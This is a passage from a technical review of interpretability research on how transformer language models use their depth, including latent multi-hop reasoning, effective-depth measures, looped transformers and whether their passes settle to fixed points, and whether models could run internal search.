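In a stricter version of the test, the researchers looked for results that the model reuses at later tokens. They skipped a layer only up to a chosen position and measured the effects only after it. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on these later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The architecture partly explains this, because layer 70's output at one position can reach later positions only through layers 71 to 80, while layer 10's output can reach them through layers 11 to 80.

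The logit lens predictions also began to approach the final output at about the middle of the model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half refines the probabilities for the current token. This is refinement in the sense of the readout claim, but the skipping results count against the correction claim. If the later layers were correcting a shared draft, skipping one would strongly change the updates that follow, as it does with the steps of Newton's rule. A weaker effect is still possible. For example, the partial reversal that Patrawala and colleagues found between neighbouring layers would change the next update by about a fifth.

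Not every model divides into halves this way. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers mostly worked independently, and the model began to combine information across positions only around layer 40.

### Difficulty and the depth score

To test whether later steps of a problem use later layers, Csordás and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one token and one layer with an average vector. If this "residual erasure" barely changes the answer, the layers above no longer depend on that position. In a sum with several steps, the numbers for the last step should keep affecting the answer in later layers than the other numbers do, since the model cannot use them until it has finished the earlier steps. But in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, all the numbers stopped mattering around the middle of the model. The results for a question that chained two facts were less clear. The Qwen 3 models used more of their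 layers, but they did not use deeper layers for later steps.

A summary measure, the depth score, gave the same result on more problems. If e_l is the importance of layer l, the score is

d = (sum over layers of l × e_l) / (sum over layers of e_l),

which is the average position of the important layers. The score did not rise with the difficulty level of problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, or with the number of linked facts in questions from MQuAKE. There were 20 examples at each level. The researchers conclude that the models process everything "with a fixed circuit on a fixed computation budget".

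However, the depth score could miss additional computation. It gives the average layer at which the work happens, which need not change when the amount of work does. Work spread evenly over layers 20 to 30 has an average of layer 25, and so does work spread evenly over layers 15 to 35. The importance values also come from effects on later token positions. If a model finishes a chain in layer 50 at the position where its answer begins, that layer determines the next word, but later positions may never use its output. MATH's difficulty levels also need not correspond to the number of serial steps. A problem may be hard because it needs an unusual idea, and a model that writes out its solution can produce each token with a short computation.

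The small samples are also a limitation, because taking the maximum helps only with behaviour that occurs somewhere in the sample. A sample of ten prompts has about a 90% chance of missing behaviour that occurs on one prompt in a hundred.

Csordás and colleagues also asked whether a deeper model computes anything that a shallower one does not. They paired each layer of a 28-layer Qwen 2.5 model with each layer of a 48-layer one and trained a linear map for each of the 1,344 pairs to predict the larger model's state from the smaller one's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. The researchers infer that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. But even the best match can leave a lot unexplained, and a new intermediate result that made up only a small part of the vector would hardly affect the overall error. The experiment also covered just one pair of models.

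Depth does seem to help. Among 132 open models, deeper ones scored better on standard benchmarks, even after the researchers controlled for width. If these models don't use their extra layers for longer chains of reasoning, the benefit must come from something else, such as finer adjustments to the output.

### Models trained from scratch on arithmetic

Csordás and colleagues also trained two small models on arithmetic, a standard transformer and MoEUT, and these did use more depth for later steps. MoEUT is a universal transformer that reuses its layers and has many small subnetworks, or experts, to choose from. The pattern was clearest in MoEUT. Sharing layers should help with serial problems, because an operation learned for an early step can be reused for a later one.

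How much depth the models used also depended on what they had to predict. Language models normally learn to predict all of their training text, including the numbers in a question, which are impossible to guess. The standard transformer made little use of the second half of its layers when it had to predict the questions as well as the answers, but it used significantly more layers when it learned only the answers. MoEUT used more of its depth than the standard transformer in both cases.

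Models that used more depth did not always score higher. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT scored 63% when trained to predict only the answers and 36% when trained to predict the questions too. The standard transformer scored 48% and 41%, so it beat MoEUT in the second case.

These experiments show that a stack of different layers can learn to use more depth for later steps. But the erasure results for the small models come from four examples inspected by eye, and every model got one of the four wrong. Changing an already trained model may be harder. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic, the effect was largely confined to the last one or two tokens before the answer.

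### Effective depth in other models

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the study to twelve models based on Qwen 2.5, with 28 to 64 layers. It defines effective depth as the layer at which a model switches from building features to refining its output. The paper locates this layer in three ways: where the updates start to point along the residual stream, where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and where more than 30% of the lens's top five tokens match the final top five.

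By the first measure, the four base models, from smallest to largest, switched at 61%, 61%, 58% and 69% of their depth on HellaSwag, a test of everyday text completion. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models have more effective layers but use about the same proportion of their layers. But on GSM8K the figures ranged from 43% to 73%, so the proportion is only roughly constant.

Models trained to write long chains of reasoning did not use more depth either. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter version switched at 67% and its base model at 73%. On the much harder AIME competition problems, both switched at 73%. Hu and colleagues attribute these models' better reasoning to the longer text they write, not to deeper computation for each token.

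They also found no consistent effect of task difficulty. By the first measure, the 14-billion-parameter base model switched at 58% on HellaSwag and 65% on both sets of math problems, a small increase. The KL measure gave 85%, 85% and 90%, and the overlap measure gave 96% on all three.

The measures disagree by more than most of the differences they were meant to detect. For the 32-billion-parameter base model on GSM8K, they put the switch at 73%, 91% and 94% of the depth. One small model had an effective depth of 7% by the KL measure on GSM8K, but 75% and 89% on the other two tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable. None of the measures counts serial steps, since they detect only a change in the updates or the point where the output becomes readable. The late overlap figures fit poorly with the idea that half the network refines a readable draft, unless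 the logit lens decodes these models badly.

The same general pattern appears in protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied 26 variants from seven model families by skipping layers while the models processed 40 sequences. In most families, late layers had little effect on later computation at other positions, and in the ESM2 family this became clearer as models grew from 35 million to 15 billion parameters. In ESM3, however, the weakest effects came mostly from early layers, and in ProGen3, which activates only some of its experts at a time, the pattern did not strengthen with size.

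The protein results can't be explained by language or next-token prediction alone, because some of these models learn to fill in masked positions instead. They are weaker evidence on whether harder problems use more depth, since Siji and colleagues did not sort the proteins by how many steps they require.

### Longer chains with one-word answers

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* They point out that both earlier studies of difficulty averaged their measurements over all the tokens of an answer. They used short family stories with one-word answers, so the model had to work out the answer in one pass. For example, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". There were 100 stories of each length, from two to ten links.

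In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers about short stories appeared in the logit lens several layers before correct answers about long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. By itself, this is weak evidence that longer stories need more steps. A model may be more confident about short stories, and an answer with a stronger signal will rank first at an earlier layer even if the same layers produce it.

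Activation patching gives better evidence. Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and then restored the original state at one position and layer. This showed at which layers the information left the changed word and reached the end of the prompt. As the stories got longer, the models generally started moving information between positions at earlier layers and used more layers to do it. The depth score could miss this or even fall, because it measures how high the important layers are, and the extra work extended into lower ones.

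Curth and colleagues describe the evidence from pretrained models as limited. They found clearer evidence in GPT-2 and Pythia models that they fine-tuned on the stories, especially when the fine-tuning did not have to preserve general language ability. The fine-tuned models used more layers overall for longer stories and reached plausible answers earlier for shorter ones.

### Two facts recalled in one pass

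If a model chains two facts, it should first produce the intermediate result and then use it. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* with 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". In this example, the intermediate result, called the bridge entity, is Stevie Wonder.

For the first step, they checked whether the logit lens score for "Stevie" was higher than when the prompt named a different song. For the second, they nudged the internal state in the direction that raised this score and checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Each test would succeed half the time by chance.

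In Llama 2 7B, the first test succeeded on up to 71% of prompts and the second on up to 64%, taking the best layer for each. In the 70-billion-parameter model, these figures were 78% and 61%. Both tests succeeded together on up to 46% of prompts in the smaller model, against 25% by chance. But two unrelated events with probabilities of 71% and 64% would coincide 45% of the time, so the combined figure doesn't show that the model uses Stevie Wonder on the same prompts where it recalls him. The evidence was much stronger for some types of question, up to 23% of the 52 tested.

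Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, followed the two steps through the layers. They excluded questions that a model could answer from a shortened prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is" instead of "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To read an internal state, they inserted it into a second prompt and had the model describe what it represented. The bridge entity, here John Lennon, usually appeared at the word "Imagine" in early layers. The answer, Yoko Ono, appeared in later layers at the end of the prompt. Blocking attention between these two positions in the middle layers often changed the answer.

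The table gives average results from Biran and colleagues. The layer numbers are for questions the models answered correctly. The last column is for questions they got wrong even though they could recall both facts separately.

| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity first readable | Answer first readable | Failures repaired by back-patching at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 42% |
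| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62% |

Back-patching copies a state from a later layer into an earlier one and runs the model from there, so the layers in between can process that state again. Biran and colleagues tried it because they suspected that a model may resolve the first of two facts too late, after the layers that store the second have already run. This problem is an example of the limitation described in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, that a feedforward model cannot call the same module twice.

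The repair rates are upper limits because the attempt that counted was chosen using the correct answer, as were the layer sequences that Li and colleagues built for each question, and a 32-layer model has about 500 pairs of layers to try. However, the successful pairs followed a pattern, and moving late states at the last token to early layers worked best. Inserting states from unrelated prompts would show how much of the improvement comes from having so many attempts.

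*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* offers further evidence that where a model stores a fact may matter. The 2024 study fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts, so the models could not have memorized the combinations. They failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. This may be because pretraining stores well-known facts at several depths, while fine-tuning stores a new one in fewer places.

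Some of the most direct evidence that later layers build on earlier results comes from replacing an intermediate result. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced how these features affected one another. In one path, Dallas led to Texas, which combined with "capital" to lead to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

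The same model had a shortcut to Austin that bypassed the intermediate step, so chaining and lookup can both contribute to a single answer. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are the successes. The Dallas case therefore shows that such a circuit exists, but not that it is common.

Gurnee and colleagues later tested the idea on 50 questions. In one, the model must identify the animal that spins webs as a spider before it can give the number of legs. Swapping the Jacobian-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate result took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's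 depth, which makes it unlikely that the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8".

### How the averages and the circuits fit together

Both kinds of result can be right, partly because predicting most tokens does not require a chain of dependent steps. A written solution to a GSM8K problem includes each intermediate result, so the next token may need only one operation. An experiment on such text would find little serial computation within a pass even if the model were capable of it. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar contrast when they removed the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions at each position. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but disturbed most predictions on ordinary text far less.

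Much of the two-step recall also happens before the depth where Csordás and colleagues found that layers stop building on one another. In five of the six models in the table, both the bridge entity and the answer were readable, on average, before the middle of the stack. The later layers could then have turned the answer into a prediction. The steps may actually happen somewhat later than these averages, though, because the method passes each state through additional layers before reading it, and those layers could finish an incomplete computation.

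An arithmetic example from Claude Opus 4.5 shows serial computation well into the second half of the model, which is harder to reconcile with the view that the second half only refines. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues found that 21 reached the top of the Jacobian lens ranking at around 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the last layers. Activation patching confirmed that these depths mattered for the calculation. One expression in a different model doesn't overturn the Llama results, but it is evidence against applying them to every transformer.

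The swaps show that some models compute an intermediate result and then use it, so the broader claim that models never break a problem into parts is harder to defend. It is still uncertain how often they do this, and whether the number of steps adapts to the problem beyond the modest effect Curth and colleagues found.

### A fixed budget for internal search

Limited depth also limits internal search. If a model has L layers, needs a of them to read the problem and b to turn the result into a word, and each round of search takes s layers, the number of rounds for each token is at most

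(L − a − b)/s.

The Opus 4.5 example allows a rough estimate of this budget. Gurnee and colleagues found readable intermediate concepts in the layers from about 38% to 92% of the depth. If every round took 8% of the depth, as the step from 21 to 42 did, six complete rounds would fit. Doubling a number is much easier than evaluating a chess position, so a realistic search would probably fit fewer rounds.

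Earlier tokens do not extend this chain, because a result in layer 30 at one position can affect only layer 31 and above at later positions. The model has to write a result as a token to make it available to the lower layers. A search that needs more rounds than the layers allow must therefore continue in the written text, examine more candidates in parallel, or return an approximate answer. The results for long-reasoning models fit the first option, since those models write more without appearing to use more depth per token.

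A search that took longer on harder problems would also probably fail beyond a certain length. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that when models had to answer chained questions immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. If every step succeeded independently at the same rate, the two-step scores would imply three-step scores of 46% and 17%. The actual scores fell further, as one would expect if the models were running out of layers, but the additional facts may have been harder to recall.

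The lack of a strong link between difficulty and depth is evidence against a search that runs longer on harder problems. It is much weaker evidence against a search that always runs for two or three rounds, because such a search would use the same layers on every problem, so the depth score would not change with difficulty.

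## Looped and universal transformers: whether repeated layers settle

A looped transformer runs one block of layers several times, which can raise the limit that depth sets on internal search. Such a model repeats its layers by design, so the open question is how this repetition affects the residual stream. The state may settle at a fixed point, which another pass leaves unchanged, or it may cycle or drift.

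### How the architecture works

A few opening layers turn the tokens into an input representation, e. The repeated block then updates a state x a total of r times, and a few closing layers turn the last state into a prediction:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), e), for t = 0, …, r − 1.

F has no layer or pass subscript because its weights are the same on every pass. Many models feed e back into the block on each pass, which is called input injection. Others use the input only as the starting state.

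*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) traces the looped design to universal transformers, which Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2018. A universal transformer can learn when to stop at each token position. On each pass, a small unit gives the position a halting probability, and the position stops changing once the sum of these probabilities gets close to one. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, it would stop after the third pass. The unit learns to stop when stopping helps the prediction, whether or not the state has settled.

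Deep equilibrium models, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun proposed in 2019, have no set number of passes. They define the final state as a solution of x* = F(x*, e) and use a root-finding routine to look for it. Training can then use the solution to calculate how a change in the weights would move it, without storing the routine's intermediate steps.

Researchers have since built language models on the same principle. Huginn and Ouro, both from 2025, were trained from scratch with loops. Other researchers retrofitted ordinary models, such as Llama 3.2 1B, by repeating some of their middle layers. The table describes the four main models in Blayney and colleagues' study and gives the average number of passes where the number varied during training.

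| Model | Opening, repeated and closing layers | Passes in training | Input injection | Settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | No |

Ouro is also trained differently, to produce a usable prediction after every pass. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes this about the larger Ouro-2.6B.

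### Which models settle

Blayney and colleagues ran the models for 128 passes on 256 problems from GSM8K and treated the last state as an approximate fixed point. For each layer, they measured how far the residual stream was from that state after each earlier pass. The distance fell quickly in Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae, while Ouro kept drifting. Ouro was trained with four passes, so most of the 128 were far beyond its training, but Parcae was trained with an average of only eight and still settled.

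The distance has to reach zero at pass 128 in any model, so the evidence for settling is how early it falls. Shrinking steps would not be enough to show settling, because Ouro's steps also became small. If a state moves by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, it still travels about as far between passes 64 and 128 as it did between passes 32 and 64. Comparing only angles also made some untrained models without input injection look as if they converged, because the stream vector grew so long that new updates hardly changed its direction.

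Another test checks whether settling matters to the model's output. Normally, on each pass, a token attends to the keys and values that earlier tokens produced on the same pass. The test makes it use the ones from their final pass on every pass, which should do little harm if the earlier tokens settled quickly. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which this barely changed Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but made Ouro's collapse. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a separate measurement consistent with the Huginn result: the relative change in Huginn's keys from one pass to the next fell steadily from 0.54 to 0.014.

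Tokens in the same text settle at different times. Huang and colleagues counted a token as settled once its state changed by less than 2% on every further pass, and found that later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones. In Huginn, Blayney and colleagues found that about 0.02% of tokens never settled and kept circling or sliding when there was no system prompt, and 0.14% did so with a long one. These figures depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by inspecting the trajectories.

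### A settled model keeps moving

The state can be the same at the end of every pass and still change within each pass. Suppose the block has two layers. The first halves the state and adds 3, and the second subtracts 1. Starting from 0, the values after the first layer are 3, 4, 4.5 and 4.75, approaching 5, and those after the second are 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, approaching 4. The state therefore approaches a cycle that alternates between 5 and 4. Blayney and colleagues prove that, in general, if the block as a whole has reached a fixed point, each layer's output also stays the same from pass to pass. These outputs can differ between layers, in which case the state repeats the same cycle on every pass. They also prove that attention patterns must settle as the states do.

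The layers within a cycle do different jobs. Blayney and colleagues gave each layer a mixing score, which is 0 when attention goes to a single token and 1 when it spreads evenly over all available tokens. They compared the scores over one pass through the cycle with those over the whole depth of an ordinary model. The average correlation was 0.89 for retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro. They conclude that each pass tends to repeat the stages of inference that an ordinary model goes through once.

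The two high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each profile includes the opening and closing layers, which run only once and make up eight of retrofitted Llama's 14 layers and 12 of Parcae's 18. Retrofitted Llama also started from the ordinary model it resembles. Ouro has no opening or closing layers and was trained from scratch, so its moderate correlation is cleaner evidence that a repeated block develops these stages by itself.

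Huginn is an exception, with a correlation of −0.24. Blayney and colleagues think this is because Huginn normalizes the residual stream at every layer, which prevents the very large values that drive the stages in other models. When they removed such values from retrofitted Llama, its profile also stopped resembling the ordinary model's.

In most of these models, the repeated operation is a series of different steps, which complicates using the logit lens. In Ouro's later passes, the first layers move the state out of the form that decodes to the next word, and the last layers move it back. Accuracy falls and then rises within each of these passes, so some of the improvement only recovers accuracy lost earlier in the same pass.

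Settling also weakens the tests that remove or compare layers. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) points out that skipping passes after the model reaches a fixed point leaves the output unchanged, whatever computation led there. It tested 64 looped transformers with perfect accuracy on problems of the length they had trained on. On longer problems, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%, but measurements on the settled passes could not distinguish the models that did well from those that did poorly.

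### When a loop settles

To explain why input injection helps, Blayney and colleagues use a simplified update from the designers of Parcae:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e.

The matrix A determines how much of the old state carries over, and B determines how the input enters. The full update also has a nonlinear part, which this version leaves out. In this simplified version, the state settles from every starting point only if the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The spectral radius also sets the rate at which disturbances eventually grow or shrink.

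One of the procedures for computing 1/0.6 already has this form. Adding the shortfall, 1 − 0.6x, to the draft gives

x(t+1) = 0.4x(t) + 1.

Here A is 0.4 and the injected input is 1. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by 0.4, so three passes are enough to reduce it tenfold. If A were 0.9, the state would settle at 10, and the same reduction would take about 22 passes. If A were 1, each pass would add 1, and the state would never settle. In this simplified picture, a loop without input injection has an A of 1 because the residual stream carries everything forward.

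In trained retrofitted models, Blayney and colleagues measured spectral radii of 0.48 for Llama, 0.45 for TinyLlama and 0.52 for OLMo-2. At 0.48, a disturbance would shrink to less than 1% of its size in about seven passes if A alone determined the state. They also report 0.24 for Huginn, but the analysis does not apply to Huginn or Ouro. Both normalize the residual stream itself, so their updates do not have this form.

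Even where the equation applies, a spectral radius below 1 for A does not guarantee that the full model settles, and a fixed point can be stable without it, because the nonlinear part also affects stability. In one dimension, each pass multiplies a small disturbance near the fixed point by A plus the slope of the nonlinear part. If A is 0.4 and the slope is −1.6, the factor is −1.2, so the disturbance flips sign and grows. If A is 1.2 and the slope is −0.5, the factor is 0.7, so the disturbance dies away.

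Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, tested small looped transformers with random weights. All had an A below 1, but 10–20% were still changing after 20,000 passes. In those that settled, disturbances could grow before they shrank. Buehlmaier illustrates this with a matrix whose rows are (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). Its eigenvalues are both 0.9, so every disturbance eventually disappears, but a disturbance of 1 in the second entry changes the first by 5 after one pass and by about 19 after ten. An experimenter who disturbed such a model and checked it only a few passes later would wrongly conclude that it could not recover.

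Whether the passes settle also depends on training. Huang and colleagues trained a Huginn-style model with exactly five passes. Running it for 64 passes raised perplexity by more than 25% when they had backpropagated through all five, but by at most 2% when they had backpropagated through only the last two. A plausible reason is that a model trained through every pass can learn updates that reach the right state on pass five and then move past it.

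Blayney and colleagues isolated the effect of A by replacing it with a single adjustable number in a small Parcae-style model. They trained the model with at most 16 passes, then ran it for many more. When the number was 0.25, perplexity held steady and the stages stayed the same. When it was 1, the stream kept growing, perplexity rose and the stages drifted.

### Settling, correcting errors and finding the answer

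A loop can settle without correcting errors. Suppose each pass multiplies the last term of the series by 0.4 and adds the result to the draft. The added terms shrink, so the draft settles. But the matrix that updates the draft and the last term has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.4, and the eigenvalue of 1 preserves any disturbance to the draft.

When every disturbance does shrink, the loop corrects errors in the sense that it returns to its fixed point, but that fixed point may give the wrong answer. Buehlmaier trained a small looped transformer to copy a symbol to the end of a sequence. Each position could read only itself and the position before it, so the symbol moved one place per pass. The model ran for eight passes in training and solved the task. Training also made its fixed point more stable, reducing the spectral radius of the full update from about 0.84 to 0.73. Yet the model gave the right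 answer only within a few passes of the eighth and had lost it by the time the state settled.

A loop that takes longer to settle can also appear to be searching when it is not. Some models, such as the one in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), stop when the state settles and run longer on harder problems. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (Kim, 2026) reports a similar delay in tiny looped transformers trained to decide whether a number was positive or negative. In many of them, enough evidence made the fixed point for the wrong answer disappear. When the evidence barely exceeded the amount needed, the state lingered near where that point had been. The delay grew as one over the square root of the margin, so cutting the margin to a quarter doubled the delay. These models ran longer on close decisions without examining more options.

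All 15 networks in Kim's main comparison were perfectly accurate, but they did not all behave this way. Some kept both fixed points throughout the range Kim tested. In others, the wrong answer's fixed point became unstable and the state circled around it. The random starting weights affected this behavior more than the training task did, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone how a loop reaches its decision.

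### Attractor models

Attractor models make settling part of the definition of the output. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, give the job of making a first prediction, y(0), to an ordinary stack of layers called the backbone. A smaller attractor module then computes

y(t+1) = T(y(t), y(0))

until one more application would change the state by less than a set fraction of its length, or until it reaches a maximum number of steps. In the smallest main model, the fraction was 0.0003 and the maximum was 64. A standard numerical method speeds this up by combining several recent states. Every state is in the format of the output, so the model can decode any of them as a prediction.

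The attractor module has to receive the backbone's proposal at every step. When it received the proposal only as a starting point, 12.4% of tokens settled within the limit. Adding the proposal at every step raised this to 99.7%. Starting from the proposal instead of zero also reduced the average number of steps from 14.8 to 8.4.

After training, the loop improved performance very little. The language models performed best after a single step, and nearly as well with no steps, when the researchers decoded the backbone's proposal directly. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this "equilibrium internalization". They argue that the fixed point serves as a moving target during training, and that a backbone with more capacity than the attractor module learns to produce it directly. Parcae, by comparison, improved with each additional pass until about the eighth.

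A model built and trained for iterative refinement can therefore end up producing its predictions in one pass through an ordinary stack. The architecture makes refinement possible, but finding out whether the model refines requires measuring its prediction at each step. The one-pass result may not extend to harder tasks. On difficult Sudoku puzzles, a version without a backbone solved 91.4%, while an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters solved none.

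Attractor models explicitly drive a measured quantity, the remaining change in the state, towards zero. But engineers wrote the procedure and chose that quantity, which measures only whether the state has stopped changing, not whether the prediction is good. A related design, the Equilibrium Reasoner, comes closer to search. According to *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026), it learns fixed points that correspond to valid solutions and explores them from several starting states.

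### Convergence and gradient descent

A fixed point solves an equation, but the loop that finds it need not be minimizing anything. Plain gradient descent on a quantity E moves the state by

F(x, e) − x = −η∇E(x),

where η is the step size. If such an E exists, the effect of the second entry of the state on the update to the first must equal the effect of the first entry on the update to the second. Both are the same second derivative of E, multiplied by −η. The same must hold for every pair of entries, so the Jacobian of the update, the matrix of all these effects, must be symmetric. Conversely, if it is symmetric everywhere in a region without holes, some suitable E exists there. *Improving equilibrium propagation without weight symmetry through Jacobian homeostasis* (2023) states the requirement for other networks that settle: an energy function forces the Jacobian to be symmetric.

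A simple two-dimensional spiral settles but fails this condition. Suppose each pass replaces (x, y) with (0.5x − 0.5y, 0.5x + 0.5y). Starting from (1, 0), the state moves to (0.5, 0.5), (0, 0.5) and (−0.25, 0.25), and it converges to the origin. The effect of y on the update to x is −0.5, while the effect of x on the update to y is +0.5. Because these effects differ, the spiral is not a path of steepest descent for any quantity E.

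A symmetric Jacobian is neither necessary nor sufficient for internal optimization. Many practical optimizers rescale or mix the entries of the gradient, which generally makes the Jacobian asymmetric. The spiral also reduces the state's distance from the origin at every step, though not by the steepest route. Symmetry isn't sufficient because it shows only that an observer could write down a suitable E, while internal optimization requires the model itself to represent the criterion. Every smooth one-dimensional update has a symmetric Jacobian, including the rule that adds the shortfall, which is gradient descent on 0.3x² − x.

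A looped language model fails the symmetry test for descending a single objective over a whole text, unless its tokens don't affect one another. Buehlmaier proves that when each token's update depends only on itself and earlier tokens, the Jacobian entries for later tokens' effects on earlier ones are zero. The entries for earlier tokens' effects on later ones are generally not zero, so the matrix is not symmetric. Each position could still descend its own objective while the earlier positions stay fixed, and this is the possibility worth measuring.

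The closest measurement comes from Kim's tiny networks, which had only 16 numbers in their state and one input token. The antisymmetric fraction of the Jacobian ranged from 0.067 to 0.190 at the resting states of the two types of network for which Kim reports it. Plain gradient descent has a symmetric Jacobian, for which this fraction is zero, so these networks were not doing plain gradient descent, although the asymmetry was modest. Kim was studying rotation, not optimization, and no one appears to have published the same measurement for a looped language model such as Huginn.

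The layer Jacobians of ordinary language models appear to be substantially asymmetric. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed average Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. About 98% of the eigenvalues were complex, whereas a symmetric matrix has only real ones. Late layers looked more symmetric, but mainly because the residual stream carries the old state forward unchanged. When the researchers subtracted that part from Llama's Jacobians, their measure of symmetry, which is 1 for a symmetric matrix, stayed below about 0.2 at every layer. Looped models could differ, because their weights have to work on every pass.

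Replacing the target partway through a calculation is also a less informative test in looped models. In the reciprocal calculation, it distinguished Newton's rule from the fixed series because only Newton's rule moved towards the new answer. But any loop that re-injects its input and has a single stable fixed point for each input will eventually move to the new fixed point when the input changes, whether or not the model evaluates anything. A more useful intervention would change a suspected internal criterion while leaving the injected input alone.

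### Reusing a search step

Looping removes the need to store a separate copy of a search step in every layer that uses it, which *Clarifying mesa-optimization* identified as an obstacle to search. When Huginn runs its four repeated layers 32 times, it gets 128 consecutive layers of computation from a single stored copy of those four.

Theory also suggests that looping helps. As *Rotate the Loop* (2026) summarizes, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot decide whether two points are connected in networks of arbitrary size. A repeated block can do so if the number of passes grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Each pass can join known routes end to end, doubling the distance covered from one link to two, then four, then eight. About 20 doublings are enough for a million points. This result shows only that suitable weights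 exist, and training may not find them.

Training does find a repeated step in at least one simplified setting. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) studies a textbook procedure for finding the direction that a matrix S stretches most. Each pass adds a multiple of Sa to a vector a, then rescales the result. If S is symmetric, the addition is a gradient step that increases a·Sa. This is the kind of "clean" repeated procedure that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* described as unlikely in a standard transformer.

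Looped language models still have practical limits on the search they could run. A complete search step would have to fit into Huginn's four repeated layers, or spread over several passes and keep track of which part came next. Ouro repeats 24 layers, but its training used only four passes. The state must also hold the candidates and their scores between passes, and a search can't examine anything new once the whole state has settled. If a search did fit, researchers might find it more easily than in an ordinary model, because its evaluation step could occupy the same layer on every pass.

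## What the repeated passes of a looped transformer contribute

A looped model could use its extra passes in several ways. To work out (9 + 8) × 2, it might add on one pass and multiply on a later one. It might instead compute 34 almost immediately and use the remaining passes to make that answer more probable. Or the state might contain the answer early, but in a form that the final layers can't decode until later passes convert it. Extra passes would improve the output in all three cases, so the improvement alone doesn't show what the passes do.

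### Tracking arithmetic through Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for successive steps in Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. They gave it 2,000 questions like the one above, each with three one-digit numbers, and told it to answer immediately. It got 19% right with 16 passes.

Lu and colleagues decoded the state after every layer with both the logit lens and what they call the coda lens, which first sends the state through Huginn's two closing layers, as the model does at the end of a normal run. The results differed sharply. After the last of the block's four layers, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave many digits, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer". They suggest that the fourth layer's output is unusual because both the next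 pass and the closing layers have to use it. Someone using only the logit lens might have concluded that the numbers disappear at the end of every pass.

To look for step-by-step computation, Lu and colleagues selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, as in 2 × 3 + 1. They tracked each decoder's output at the layer where it worked best. If the model multiplied first and added later, 6 should have risen in the decoders' rankings before 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few passes, and the final result was generally ahead. In most examples, the two changed places at around the sixth pass. This switch might mean that the model was revising its answer in light of the intermediate result, but Lu and colleagues left the question for later work.

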